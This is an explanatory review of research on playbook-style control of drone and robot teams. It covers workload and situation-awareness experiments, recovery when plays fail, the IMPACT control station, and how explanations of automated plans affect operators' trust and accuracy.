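Participants answered about ten percentage points more of the messages under manual control, but this amounts to less than one extra message per mission, and they did not give more correct answers. Replies were faster with plays, but this may be weaker evidence of spare attention than it seems, because reply times can be measured only for answered messages. If participants using plays tended to answer a message at once or not at all, their average reply would be fast even if they had no more attention to spare than under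 manual control.

The study therefore gives good evidence that well-chosen plays helped with particular tasks, but weak evidence that they improved the mission as a whole compared with manual control. Twelve people could easily have been too few to reveal a modest difference, so the study doesn't show that plays and manual control were equally good. The participants also worked in pairs and shared aircraft, so one partner's results could affect the other's, and the data provide less independent evidence than 12 separate operators would.

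### Managing robots one by one or as a team

An operator can also treat robots as a team without software for plays. *Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams* (Goodrich, McLain and colleagues, 2007) compares sequencing, in which the operator attends to robots one at a time, with a playbook style, in which the operator directs them in groups. With the playbook style, the operator still has to choose a play, decide which robots will take part, and notice when the play fails.

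Goodrich and colleagues report four experiments with 80 people in total. In one, 23 people guided three simulated robots to goals that reappeared at random places. They steered some robots directly and gave others only a destination. A model that assumed the sequencing style predicted how long this would take. In the most complex environment, people who had to steer at least two robots directly did better than the model predicted.

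The participants stopped assigning one robot to one goal and adopted a strategy similar to a zone defense in sports. They spread the robots out, sent each to goals that appeared nearby, and ignored distant goals. Goodrich and colleagues conclude that operators may change their management style when they have too much to do. The software had no "zone defense" play, so the participants had to carry out the strategy by hand, one robot at a time. Their behavior suggests that team-level commands would suit how people think under pressure, but it does not show how much such commands would help.

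Another experiment comes closer to a direct comparison. Eleven people directed three robots that had to tag three opponents, and each tag required two robots to be near the same opponent. A game of Tetris interrupted participants at random intervals, and they could not see or control the robots until it ended. In one condition, participants commanded robots individually, and idle robots wandered until they met an opponent and then followed it. Another condition added a "Team Move" command, which sent all three robots toward a chosen point.

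With the team command available, robots were in contact with opponents less often while the participant was directing them, but much more often during the interruptions. Participants seemed to spend more of their time planning, and their plans seemed to keep working without them. This is an advantage for someone who must look away to study a camera image. However, Goodrich and colleagues report no significance test for the comparison, and the sample was very small.

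The robots' behavior after the move also mattered. In a third condition, they stopped at the chosen point and waited for orders. Very few participants used the team command in this condition, and those who did got poor results during interruptions. A designer who wants operators to leave a play unattended therefore has to specify what the vehicles do when it ends.

The clearest workload result came from an experiment in which thirty people planned routes for three robots that had to reach three places together or in sequence while limiting their exposure to danger. One interface let people change a robot's path on a map, and software then adjusted the other paths to keep the timing right. The other interfaces showed arrival times, danger, or both, and let people adjust those directly.

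People rated the map significantly harder to use, and with it they clicked the mouse more and produced plans with more exposure to danger. They were faster with the map only when some regions were off limits. RoboFlag players benefited from being able to override plays with waypoints, but here detailed control of one robot made the team's plan worse. An important difference is that RoboFlag players could see openings that their robots' simple behaviors missed, while the route planner already had the information needed to compare paths. An operator who has information the planner lacks might still need the map.

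### Phase lines instead of waypoints

Soldiers coordinate their movements with phase lines, which are lines on a map that units reach and cross according to a shared plan. *Integrating Human-Robot Teaming Dynamics into Mission Planning Tools for Transparent Tactics* (Aldridge, Errico and colleagues, May 2025) describes a pilot study that applied phase lines to robots, with 22 cadets, staff and faculty at the US Military Academy at West Point. Participants moved four simulated robots across a field in a wedge formation, stopping at each of three phase lines to radio for permission to continue.

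Each participant performed the mission in two ways. With individual control, they set a waypoint for each robot at each line, or 12 in all. With group control, they set one waypoint per line, and the robots kept formation automatically. Group control resembles a simple play because the operator supplies only a location, and the software coordinates the team.

| Measure (average) | Individual waypoints | Group movement by phase line |
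|---|---|---|
| Situation questions answered correctly | 87.6% | 92.8% |
| Formation score, out of 12 | 9.45 | 12 |
| Rated workload, 0–100 | 14.2 | 12.5 |
| Time to complete the mission | 4.05 min | 4.32 min |

The improvement in situation awareness was significant. Researchers asked a yes-or-no question every 30 seconds while the mission continued, such as whether the robots could crash into each other. People answered more accurately when they had less to plot, although Lewis and colleagues had suspected that automatic path planning weakened awareness in teams of 24 robots. The timing of the planning may account for some of the improvement. With group control, participants planned the whole route in a separate program before the robots left and then watched the mission, whereas with individual control they planned each stage as they went.

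The formation score was perfect because the robots were designed to keep formation themselves. It shows that the automation worked, but does not measure the participants' skill in directing the team. With individual control, eight participants had at least one near collision and four had actual collisions.

Aldridge and colleagues had expected workload to fall, but the difference was not significant. Workload averaged 14 out of 100, which left little room for improvement. The mission followed a straight line across flat ground with no enemy, and the researchers called for a harder one. Their sample was also smaller than the 36 people they had calculated they needed. Mission times did not differ significantly either, perhaps because participants had to wait for permission at every line with either method.

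### Where the saved time goes

The low workload ratings at West Point can explain why group control did not reduce workload there, but ratings in the shared-aircraft study were near the middle of the scale. Workload in that study more likely did not fall because participants spent the time they saved on other parts of the mission.

Suppose that marking a civilian vehicle takes 16 seconds and that plays cut steering time from 200 seconds to 160. In an eight-minute mission with 30 vehicles, the operator could mark 20 with plays, compared with 17 or 18 under manual control. These numbers roughly match the marking rates in the study. The operator would be busy for all 480 seconds in either case and might give the same workload rating. If only 15 vehicles appeared, the operator could mark them all with either method but would have 40 more seconds of rest with plays.

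Participants in the shared-aircraft study had more work available, since even with plays they left about a third of the civilian vehicles unmarked and almost half of the messages unanswered. Fern and colleagues argue similarly, treating marking as a secondary task and suggesting that the higher accuracy reflects spare capacity.

This explanation fits the unanswered messages less well, because people with more time might be expected to answer more of them. Marking had a higher priority, which could explain some of the difference. The screen layout may also have contributed. The message window was on the left with the map, and the camera views were on the right. People kept returning to the map when they steered manually, while plays let them concentrate on the cameras. Fern and colleagues call this narrowing of attention "tunneling" and suggest that it might lessen with practice.

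Operators also spend some of the saved time keeping track of the aircraft. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) cites research from the 1990s showing that a fully automated task becomes an additional monitoring task, and people are poor at prolonged monitoring.

In Goodrich and colleagues' remaining experiment, sixteen people guided a simulated robot through a maze while solving arithmetic problems. When the robot got stuck and no alarm alerted them, people who had set waypoints took significantly longer to notice and deal with the problem than people who were steering directly. The difference disappeared when a sound and a flashing icon alerted them. A good alert can therefore let an operator use more of the time that automation saves, provided false alarms aren't so frequent that people ignore it.

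An interface that saves time can also lower workload, because other work does not always fill the time saved. In the three-mode simulation that Shively and Sadler describe, plays lowered rated workload even though people also did better on the secondary task. In Goodrich and colleagues' route-planning experiment, people had a fixed problem to solve, so an easier interface could leave them with less to do. Several RoboFlag interfaces with plays also had lower workload ratings than those with only waypoints.

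Fern and colleagues suggest that operators in their study could have handled more aircraft, because their workload ratings were moderate. The higher scores with five aircraft partly support this. But operators who miss a third of the vehicles may be keeping their workload moderate by ignoring some of the work, so their ratings are not good evidence of spare capacity. A better test would give operators few enough vehicles and messages to deal with all of them using either method. If plays reduce the effort of the mission, workload ratings should then be lower with plays, and researchers could add aircraft until operators began to miss things.

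## When no play fits or a play goes wrong

The researchers who ran the reconnaissance experiments knew which tasks operators would face and wrote plays to match. Outside a simulator, some situations will have no suitable play. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review of research on people working with automation, calls conditions that plays were not designed for "non-optimal play environments." The term comes from a 2011 paper by Miller and colleagues, who used it both when there was no play for a job and when the only available plays fit poorly. A play can also fit when the operator calls it but stop fitting later.

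Suppose an operator has three drones over a flooded town and a playbook with "search area", "follow route" and "circle point". A rescue crew asks for a drone to lead its boat through the streets, staying just ahead of it. No play does this, so the operator has to fly the drone by hand. The operator then uses "follow route" to survey the river, but the play fits poorly because the river has left its banks. The camera stays on the mapped channel and misses the water spreading through the fields. Later, the operator calls "search area" over some empty streets, and ten minutes after that a rescue helicopter arrives there. The play was the right choice when the operator called it, so choosing more carefully would not have prevented this problem.

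### How plays could make operators worse at coping

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automation in place of one's own judgment. It might lead the operator to survey the river with "follow route" just because the play is on the menu. Complacency means checking too little on automation that has worked well so far. A complacent operator might not look at the search area until the helicopter pilot complains. Operators could also lose the skill to act without plays. Someone who has called plays all year might then fly clumsily in front of the boat.

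Each of these problems would look different in an experiment. Biased operators would act promptly but choose the wrong play, and complacent operators would act late or not at all. Operators who had lost their skill might take over in time but fly badly. Response times alone could therefore reveal complacency but not the other two problems.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, finds that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated task for the operator's attention. It affects both experts and beginners, and simple practice does not cure it. Training and instructions do not reliably prevent automation bias either. These findings are a problem for playbooks because one of their main purposes is to free the operator for other work.

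Experiments with several aircraft show similar problems. In one of the Air Force simulations that Ruff and Calhoun describe, people using highly automated routing missed a routing error that came after a series of correct routes. When people did more of the routing themselves, the automation's reliability affected their performance less. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan had operators supervise four simulated aircraft at different levels of automation. The most automated setting gave the best results on several measures, but operators using it also destroyed friendly targets by mistake more often. An average score can hide such errors, which matter far more than a few seconds saved elsewhere.

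None of this automation consisted of plays, though the routing aid did a job a play would also do. An operator who has called a play knows what the vehicles are supposed to be doing, which may make a wrong result easier to spot.

### Experiments with unsuitable plays

Shaw and colleagues (2010) had participants supervise three simulated aircraft using commands at up to three levels of abstraction. The researchers varied how often tasks came up and included an unexpected event that the plays (the higher-level commands) handled badly, so participants had to use manual control.

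Participants responded to the unexpected event fastest, and performed better under both light and heavy task loads, when they had the highest-level commands and could also go back to manual control. This is evidence against the worry that people who have plays will be slow to abandon them. One plausible explanation is that the plays left participants with more attention to spare for the event.

However, a fast response does not show that participants then flew the aircraft well. They had also learned manual control recently, so the experiment could not show what happens after months of relying on plays. Each participant can provide only a little data, because people who have been surprised by one such event will expect another. An event that clearly calls for manual control may also be easier to handle than one in which a play only partly works, like the survey of the flooded river.

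The 2011 paper by Miller and colleagues reports three experiments for the US Army's Aeroflightdynamics Directorate, which studies rotorcraft and their crews. The researchers examined whether complacency, automation bias, expectations and loss of training would hurt performance when plays did not fit, covering some of the possible kinds of mismatch. The National Academies cite the paper as evidence that playbooks reduce workload even in non-optimal environments. Fern and colleagues also cite it as evidence of performance benefits.

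These brief citations support the general direction of the results but omit the details a designer would need most: how large the benefits were, how often operators went back to manual control, how long that took, and how well they performed afterward. A lower average workload could also hide a few minutes of high workload after the mismatch. It is therefore plausible that plays remain useful when they fit poorly, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that they help when they fit.

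Operators must already be familiar with general-purpose tools to fall back on them when no play fits. Fern and colleagues expected their sensor tools to help more broadly than plays, but after brief training people scored worse with the tools than with manual control.

### The rules behind an instruction

A human subordinate can often cope when instructions don't fit, because people share many unstated rules and priorities. Miller calls these the "backplane" of an instruction. For example, a quarterback who can't complete a Hail Mary pass may run with the ball without a new order because he knows the team wants to gain ground.

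Some control systems already have a simple backplane. Oil refineries and nuclear power plants have fail-safe behaviors that limit what an operator's command can do. Miller's group added plays to drone control systems that already had default behaviors, such as returning to a set point after losing the control signal. These systems also gave an alert at "bingo" fuel, the level at which an aircraft must head home to land with its reserve intact.

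Miller argues that the planner should use such rules before a play begins. Suppose a drone has fuel for 60 minutes, including a 10-minute reserve. A search takes 8 minutes to fly out, 38 to cover the area and 8 to return, or 54 in total. A planner that checks only whether the drone can get home will accept the play, but the drone will land with 6 minutes of fuel, having used 4 minutes of its reserve.

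If the system alerts the operator only at bingo fuel, the alert comes 42 minutes into the flight, when the drone has 18 minutes of fuel left. The operator must then leave part of the area unsearched or use the reserve. If the planner gives a warning when the operator calls the play, the operator can shorten the search or send a second drone. A headwind could still use up the reserve on a flight that looked safe, so the operator still needs the alert at bingo fuel.

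A fuel reserve is easy to encode because it is a number, but most of the backplane is harder. People often notice an unstated rule only when someone breaks it, so designers cannot get a full list by asking experts. Rules also conflict. For example, a drone that loses its control signal may have to cross the helicopter's path to reach its return point. An operator might also be willing to use a drone's fuel reserve if it is the only aircraft that can see a drowning person, but not to get a slightly better photograph of a bridge. Policies, the statements of priorities that Miller proposes elsewhere, could settle some of these conflicts, but someone must still foresee which priorities will clash.

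A richer backplane can also make vehicles harder to predict. Miller warns that explicit instructions and background rules can combine to produce unexpected results, even in a moderately complex system. If a drone leaves its search area, it may have a fault, or it may be following a sensible rule the operator has forgotten. The operator needs to know which before taking over.

### Noticing the trouble and finding the cause

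Recovery begins when the operator notices that something is wrong. In principle, a play makes problems easier to notice because it defines what the operator should expect. Miller compares the operator to an anesthesiologist supervising several subordinates, who submit their initial plans for review, report progress regularly, and interrupt at once if something departs significantly from the plan. Software that monitors a play could likewise alert the operator to a drone that has fallen behind.

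This works only for departures the software can recognize. In the flood example, the drone surveying the river is on course and on time, so a monitor that checks only its progress will not detect a problem. The operator has to notice that the water is somewhere else. Similarly, the National Academies point out that displays explaining what automation is doing help only after something has drawn the person's attention to them. People are most likely to miss events that are rare, unexpected, inconspicuous and away from where they are looking.

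Researchers have measured this step more often than the others. Ruff and Calhoun's participants missed the routing error. In the maze experiment by Goodrich and colleagues, people who had set waypoints were slow to notice a stuck robot unless an alarm sounded. Shaw and colleagues' response times include both noticing the event and deciding what to do, so they do not show how long each took.

The operator next has to find the cause. Suppose one of three searching drones stops halfway through its strip and starts to circle. Miller suggests asking whether the subordinate heard the instruction, whether both sides understood its terms the same way, and whether the subordinate could carry it out. The drone may have lost its radio link, used a different boundary for the search area, or met smoke that its camera can't see through. It may also be obeying a backplane rule to stay away from helicopters.

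Each cause needs a different response. Taking manual control would do nothing about the smoke, and it could be dangerous if the drone was avoiding a helicopter.

Diagnosis is harder with several vehicles, because one vehicle's mistake may cause trouble for another much later. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human–AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) used a game where people worked with several AI agents and each decision affected later ones. They found that people were biased in assigning responsibility for errors when outcomes were delayed. The game did not involve plays, but an operator might similarly blame a drone for running out of fuel when the planner had given it too large a strip. A record of which subtask failed first might reduce this bias.

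### Adjusting, replacing or canceling the play

Once the operator knows the cause, adjusting the play is often the least disruptive response. Moving the edge of the search area could keep all three drones away from the helicopter while the search continues. Replacing the play makes more sense when its basic method is wrong, as with "follow route" and the flooded river. Canceling the play stops a harmful action quickly, but the drones then need a safe default, such as climbing to separate heights and circling, so that the operator doesn't have to give all three new orders immediately.

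RoboFlag players used waypoints to override brittle plays, but intermediate controls can be quicker. Shively's 2015 presentation *Human Autonomy Integration* gives the example of delivery drones. A high-level play reroutes a drone around strong winds, a lower-level play changes its delivery point, and a "nudge" moves it 25 feet to the left before it drops the package. Full manual control remains available for abnormal situations. Different drones can be at different levels of control at once, though the Air Force experiments with mixed levels suggest that operators may lose track of which drone is in which mode.

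Shively also reports a simulation in which pilots of uncrewed aircraft responded to instructions from air traffic control. One interface allowed only waypoints, another provided an autopilot panel for quick entries, and a third used a stick and throttle. Pilots complied significantly faster when they used the autopilot panel or the stick than when they used waypoints. An operator who abandons a play in an emergency may therefore need something faster than the waypoint editor, even though waypoints give precise control.

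The speed of returning a drone to automation also matters, because an operator who takes over one drone leaves the others unattended until handing it back. In a critique of the control station for the Reaper, a large military drone, Shively notes that turning on the autopilot could take 22 keystrokes.

*FleetScape* (2026) presents a system for supervising drone fleets on a virtual map table and describes changes of control as among the most demanding events in supervision. It also identifies two earlier fleet-planning systems in which operators had to leave the mission view to control a single vehicle. An operator who did so during an emergency would lose sight of the plan for the rest of the fleet.

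### Catching up with the other vehicles

Making the first drone safe is not enough to recover the mission, because the others kept moving while the operator dealt with it, and one of them may now need help.

*Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) models how long vehicles wait for their operator. A vehicle may wait because the operator is working out how to help it, is serving other vehicles, or has not realized that it needs help. Including these waits cut the predicted number of aircraft that one person could control by up to 67 percent. The last kind, caused by lost situation awareness, was the largest source of delay. Even in a highly automated system where the operator intervened only in exceptional cases, it reduced capacity by 36 percent.

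The fan-out formula, 1 + NT/IT, shows the effect. Suppose each drone can run alone for 180 seconds (NT) and then needs 20 seconds of attention (IT). The limit is 10 drones. If the operator also takes 20 seconds to notice that a drone needs help and understand its situation, each service takes 40 seconds, and the limit falls to 5.5, or five whole drones.

Briefly orienting the operator can improve what they do next. Ruff and Calhoun describe an experiment on switching between the cameras of two distant aircraft. An ordinary switch showed the new picture immediately. The alternative faded the old picture into computer-generated imagery, moved the viewer to a virtual position about 12,000 feet above the second aircraft, and descended to its camera. The automatic version took 7.5 seconds.

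Participants made better decisions about where to move the new camera after the transition, even though they had to wait for the picture. The results also supported letting them look around from the high position and choose when to descend. After a play fails, an operator may do better by looking over the whole area for a few seconds before giving the next drone an order. However, these participants had only two cameras to keep track of, which is much easier than tracking a dozen vehicles, and they were not recovering from a failed play.

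These experiments and models cover parts of a recovery, but none follows an operator from the first sign of trouble with a play until every vehicle is back under control. A full recovery could take much longer than the response times suggest.

### Does flexible control keep operators in practice?

Flexible control might protect operators from losing their skills. An operator who often adjusts plays and sets waypoints, and occasionally flies by hand, will have practiced all three before an emergency. The National Academies cite experiments in which periods of manual work during automated tasks kept people more engaged and helped them retain their skills. People in the Air Force simulations also seemed slightly more alert when they set the automation level themselves.

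In the wider research on automation, Onnasch and colleagues (2014), whom the National Academies quote, found a "lumberjack effect", in which more automation improves performance when nothing goes wrong but makes people more dependent on it, which can lead to worse results when it fails. Endsley (2017) argues that the more reliable automation becomes, the less prepared people are to take over. Endsley counts automation as greater when it covers more functions, longer periods or longer sequences of tasks. A good play does all three, so improving the playbook could make its rare failures harder to handle.

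Operators who are free to fly by hand have little reason to do so when the plays work, so those with the best plays might get the least practice at manual control. Scheduled periods of manual flying would solve that problem, but operators would lose some of the benefit of plays during those periods.

Practicing manual control may not restore situation awareness, either. The National Academies cite an experiment by Kaber and Endsley (2004) in which the level of automation mainly affected situation awareness, while the share of time spent under manual control mainly affected workload. If the same holds for plays, an hour of manual flying in the morning might maintain an operator's manual skills without helping the operator follow what 12 automated drones are doing that afternoon.

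Shaw and colleagues' result is compatible with the lumberjack effect. Plays may free enough attention for a recently trained operator to respond quickly, while years of relying on them may gradually weaken the skills needed to respond. A test would need one group that mostly calls plays for several months and another that regularly mixes plays with manual control. Both groups would then face the same unexpected failure, and researchers would score how soon they noticed it, whether they found the cause, and how well they controlled the vehicles afterward. In 2022, the National Academies listed the effects of playbooks on situation awareness as a research gap.

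Even an expert at flying one drone can't fly 12 at once, so the fallback for a large team has to be a simpler play or a safe default for most of the vehicles, with manual control of perhaps one. Operators need to practice deciding which vehicle to take over and what to do with the rest. A commentary in War on the Rocks, a defense publication, argues that current Air Force manuals do not teach this kind of supervision beyond approving or vetoing actions that follow from preprogrammed rules. It proposes an "agent manual" organized around supervising the aircraft's software, which would train people to expect surprises from the software.

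## Showing the operator what a play will do: the IMPACT control station

An operator who sees a plan before the vehicles move can reject a bad one instead of having to recover from it. IMPACT, a prototype control station, shows what such a preview requires besides a list of plays. The US Air Force Research Laboratory led its development, with other parts of the military, in the mid-2010s. The name stands for Intelligent Multi-UxV Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies, where "UxV" means any uncrewed vehicle. In the full version, one person defends a simulated military base with 12 vehicles, four each in the air, on the ground and on the water.

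The operator sits in front of four monitors. The top one shows a map of every vehicle's current position, and the operator calls and edits plays on a touchscreen below it. The left monitor shows reference information, and the right one shows images from the vehicles' cameras. A separate sensor operator interprets the images and reports by chat or radio. This leaves the IMPACT operator more attention for directing vehicles than participants had in most reconnaissance experiments.

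### From a request to a moving vehicle

Suppose the base commander asks by chat for an aircraft to watch the flight line, where aircraft are parked. The operator calls the "air surveillance" play and selects the flight line as its location. The software can work out the rest from these two choices.

Rowe, Spriggs and Hooper (2015), in *Fusion*, describe the software framework under IMPACT. An intelligent agent chooses a vehicle, a planner works out its route, and the station displays a candidate plan. If the operator accepts the plan, the vehicle sets off and another component monitors its progress. The components are separate programs that exchange messages in different formats, but they look like one system to the operator.

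The agent considers travel time, fuel and environmental conditions, and the planner finds the quickest route that avoids no-fly zones. The map shows the proposed route as a dashed line, which becomes solid once the play is running. Each play has its own color, shared by all its vehicles and their routes. The play's icon is a circle containing a plus sign for a point, a line for a road or a square for an area. Marks on the rim show the types of vehicle involved.

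Rowe and colleagues call the lower screen a "sandbox" because the operator can try out and alter proposals there without the vehicles acting on them. A separate map of the current situation makes the operator less likely to mistake a proposed patrol for one already guarding a gate.

The operator can change the proposal in the Play Workbook, a panel of settings such as sensor type, the play's priority, target size and the shape of the path the aircraft flies while it watches. The most valuable settings let the operator enter facts the software may lack. If haze has just settled over the flight line, the agent may propose an aircraft whose camera can't see through it. Once the operator enters the poor visibility, the agent can propose another aircraft. The operator can also build a play almost from scratch or, in the full version, steer a vehicle manually.

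To compare options, the operator can ask aloud which vehicle would reach the flight line fastest and get a spoken and written answer. The operator then approves the plan by clicking a check mark or saying "Confirm".

Operators can easily forget this last step. In the main evaluation of IMPACT, two operators called plays by voice, did not confirm them, and went on to call others. The unconfirmed plays stayed open on the screen, and the operators took an average of 14 minutes to deal with them. Requiring approval protects against a bad plan, but it can also leave a good plan unused while the operator believes a vehicle is on its way. A reminder after half a minute would probably have helped.

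### Watching the plan and repairing it

A list of active plays shows how each is progressing. The monitoring software also alerts the operator if a vehicle will be late (Frost, Ruff and Behymer, 2022, *Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface*).

Suppose a ground vehicle has to travel 3 kilometers to a gate at 30 kilometers per hour, so the plan allows six minutes. After three minutes it has covered only 1 kilometer. At that speed the remaining 2 kilometers will take six more minutes, and the vehicle will arrive three minutes late. Software that compares progress with the plan can warn the operator three minutes before the vehicle is due. If the warning came only after the vehicle missed its arrival time, the operator would have no time to send another vehicle.

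The operator can then edit the running play, for instance by assigning a different vehicle, or replace it with another play at the same place. Rowe and colleagues also designed the framework to record everything, so that an operator could rewind the mission and review what happened. This could help after a failure that began several minutes earlier, when the operator was busy with another vehicle.

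As with the drone surveying the flooded river, this kind of monitoring can't detect a mistake in the plan itself, such as the wrong gate.

### Mouse, touch and speech

IMPACT's developers let operators carry out every step of calling a play by mouse, touch or speech, and expected them to switch between these as the work required. Operators tried two successive versions of the station, and in both they used the mouse almost exclusively.

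| | First version | Full version |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 6 | 12 |
| Plays | 13 | 25, plus two kinds of patrol |
| Operators who finished | 6 | 8 |
| Time using IMPACT in missions | 20 minutes | Two one-hour missions |
| Words the speech system knew | 84 | 322 |
| Word error rate for valid commands | 22.0% | 23.4% |
| Use of speech to call plays | By two operators | 3 of 388 plays |
| Use of touch to call plays | By one operator, never successfully | None |

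The speech system got more than a fifth of the words wrong, even when operators used commands it was built to accept. If errors were independent, it would recognize a six-word command such as "air surveillance at the flight line" correctly only about one time in five. The developers expanded the system from about 2,000 phrases to tens of millions so that operators could speak more naturally, but the error rate did not fall. The error rate was 34 percent when commands outside the system's grammar were included.

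Touch input also had problems. In the first version, the play icons were about 6 millimeters across, and operators sometimes had to press one three times. The developers enlarged the icons to about 8 millimeters, still half the width that a US military design standard recommends. They also installed a larger screen, which made operators reach farther. The results are therefore a poor guide to how well touch would work with a better layout.

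They are also specific to operators at a desk, who had their hands free and could look at the screen. A mouse works best in those conditions, but a soldier in a moving vehicle might choose speech. In an earlier flight demonstration over an urban area, an operator who called plays by voice for several aircraft reacted significantly faster to events, because speech bypassed layers of menus. Members of the security forces who tried IMPACT liked the spoken commands because they resembled radio dispatches. In the first version, successful spoken calls took only about 2.5 seconds longer than successful mouse calls.

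Operators chose speech to get most of the information they needed to answer the commander's questions, such as how long a vehicle would take to reach a gate. A spoken question could replace several steps of looking up vehicles and working out routes. When it did, speech was useful even if the operator had to repeat the question. The most popular way to call plays was a small "radial" menu, which seven of the eight operators used. An operator could right-click a place on the map and pick from the plays that made sense there.

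### Remembering what needs doing

An operator with 12 vehicles also has to remember which requests are still waiting, so IMPACT includes a to-do list called the Task Manager. *Collaboration Interface Supporting Human-Autonomy Teaming for Unmanned Vehicle Management* (Frost, Calhoun and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that turns events reported in chat into task icons. In the version used for the main evaluation, a message about an unidentified boat produced a task with the steps the base's checklist required. Selecting a step could open the right play, ready for the operator to adjust. Three of the eight operators called plays this way, two of them as their main method.

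The list shows the reason for calling each play, which a map of routes cannot show. An operator who returns from an interruption can see that the boat still needs a second vehicle. The software can misread a chat message, so the operator needs access to the original.

An early design gave the human and the software separate queues and let them exchange tasks. A "working agreement" specified in advance which tasks the software could take on and under what conditions. The designers expected the Task Manager to reduce forgotten tasks after interruptions, but they had not yet tested this.

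Later work extended the list to teams. Frost, Ruff and Behymer report ratings from 24 people who defended a base, half with a human teammate and half with an automated one. Each teammate had a separate set of vehicles. Participants rated the Task Manager between 4.0 and 4.5 out of 5 for its appearance, icons, priorities and clarity about the next step. But they also wanted to see progress without opening each task, to know which play belonged to which task, and to see at a glance who was responsible for what.

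The redesign puts a bar under each task icon, with one section per subtask that fills in when the subtask is complete. Tasks now appear in columns according to who has them. The operator normally sees "mine" and "shared" and can open more columns for teammates. All plays for a task now share its color, so the operator can easily see that two plays respond to the same event but can no longer tell them apart by color alone.

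Frost and colleagues had not yet compared the new version with the old. They planned to explore loans, in which one operator asks to borrow another's vehicle for a set time or a particular task. Pairs of operators in Fern and colleagues' shared-aircraft experiment already had to request aircraft from each other. Plays complicate loans because the vehicle may be halfway through a job. If a drone leaves a patrol of three, the lender needs to see the gap in coverage before agreeing, and the planner needs the drone's return time.

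### What the main evaluation compared

The main evaluation tested the full version of IMPACT. All eight participants had military experience. Six had flown uncrewed aircraft, one had operated their sensors, and one was an expert in base defense. After a full day of training, each completed four hour-long missions, two with IMPACT and two with a baseline station. The researchers adjusted mission complexity by changing the number and timing of tasks, and they varied the order in which participants used the two stations.

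Participants performed better with IMPACT than with the baseline on several mission measures. They needed significantly fewer mouse clicks to set vehicles to work, rated the station more usable, and preferred it. Draper, Calhoun and colleagues (2017) conclude in *Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)* that the approach supports effective management of a dozen simulated vehicles.

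The baseline, meant to represent the best existing control stations, had no plays and no speech control. The evaluation therefore compared having plays with not having them, but IMPACT also added an agent to choose vehicles, displays that explained its choices, a menu on the map, and spoken answers to questions. Any of these could have produced part of the improvement.

The researchers designed IMPACT using ecological interface design, in which displays directly show the limits and possibilities of the work so that people don't have to calculate them. A good display of this kind should help with practiced actions, familiar situations that have a known procedure, and new problems that require reasoning. The researchers took the results as support for this approach, but a plainer screen with the same plays and planner might have done just as well. Only a third condition with such a screen could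 show how much the displays contributed.

The design also nearly guarantees fewer clicks, since a play replaces several commands with one. The mission scores are more informative, though the tasks suited the plays. The developers had studied the work of base defense experts and drone operators and written 25 plays for the kinds of events that came up in the missions. With eight people, the evaluation is good evidence that a well-matched station of this kind can help experienced operators, but weak evidence about how much it helps.

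Participants called 388 plays in 16 hours of missions with IMPACT, about one every two and a half minutes, and still kept up with the work better than they did without plays. This is more convincing evidence that plays help than preference alone would have been. When NASA researchers tested an automated assistant for people supervising several small drones over wildfires, participants seemed to prefer having it, but their performance, workload, situation awareness and trust did not differ significantly with and without it.

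### How much explanation a plan needs

Other experiments isolate one of the things that IMPACT combined, the explanation that comes with a proposed plan. Researchers call this transparency. Many of them use a model with three levels, known as the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model, or SAT. Applied to the flight line example, the levels might look like this:

| Level | What it covers | Example |
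|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the automation intends | "Aircraft 3 will watch the flight line." |
| 2 | Its reasons | "Aircraft 1 is closer, but its camera can't see through haze." |
| 3 | The expected outcome | "Arrival in four minutes. The north gate has no air cover until 14:20." |

Only the third level shows the operator that the gate will be uncovered, a consequence not revealed by the choice of aircraft or the reason for it.

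Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, varied how much explanation people received while directing a mixed group of vehicles. Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020), in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, did the same in a base defense task. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, summarize both studies as showing that people judged the automation's advice more accurately with more explanation, without taking longer or reporting more workload. Trust and usability ratings also rose.

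Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017), in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, found that adding the automation's uncertainty to the display did not increase trust further. Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2017), in *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming*, warn that showing uncertainty may even reduce trust and usability. Lower trust is not necessarily a fault, because an operator ought to trust an uncertain plan less.

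Ambiguous details are harder to justify showing. In research on routing a convoy, an agent recommended a change of route, and at the next level of transparency it added a reason, such as dense fog. At the highest level it also gave the age of the report. An hour-old report of fog may no longer be true, so the operator had to decide how much weight to give it. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency's Effect On Operator Workload*, found that ambiguous information at the highest level increased effort and complacent behavior. The age of a report would be more useful if the software also showed how the plan would change if the fog had cleared.

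### Explanations and wrong plans

Experiments by Tatasciore and colleagues show most clearly the effect of explanations when the automation is wrong. Participants chose one of two vehicles for a search. Each vehicle had scores for travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect it, and each mission weighted these scores differently. Software called the Recommender proposed one vehicle as Plan A, and the participant could accept it or choose Plan B.

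Suppose speed and staying hidden each count for 40 percent and fuel for 20. The aircraft is faster and the boat is harder to detect, so the choice depends on fuel. Rain on the aircraft's route will make it burn more fuel than the boat, but the Recommender doesn't account for the rain and proposes the aircraft. With little explanation, the participant sees the weight the Recommender gives each factor. The full explanation adds a graph of the Recommender's calculations, in which the aircraft's fuel bar has no rain symbol. A careful participant can spot the omission and choose the boat.

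In the 2024 experiment, 131 students each judged 200 such proposals, three quarters of which were correct. They were faster and more accurate with the full explanation, and they reported less workload. Some participants also saw whether the Recommender was "somewhat" or "highly" confident, but this brought no overall benefit. When the displayed confidence was lower, people rejected more of the wrong proposals but also more of the right ones.

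Accuracy improved, but Tatasciore and colleagues found a worrying pattern when they pooled six experiments with the same or a very similar task. The full explanation helped people accept correct proposals but did not significantly help them reject incorrect ones, and it made them more inclined to agree in general. In an experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, more explanation made people worse at telling good advice from bad. A detailed graph can persuade someone who doesn't check it, and the absence of the rain symbol is easy to miss.

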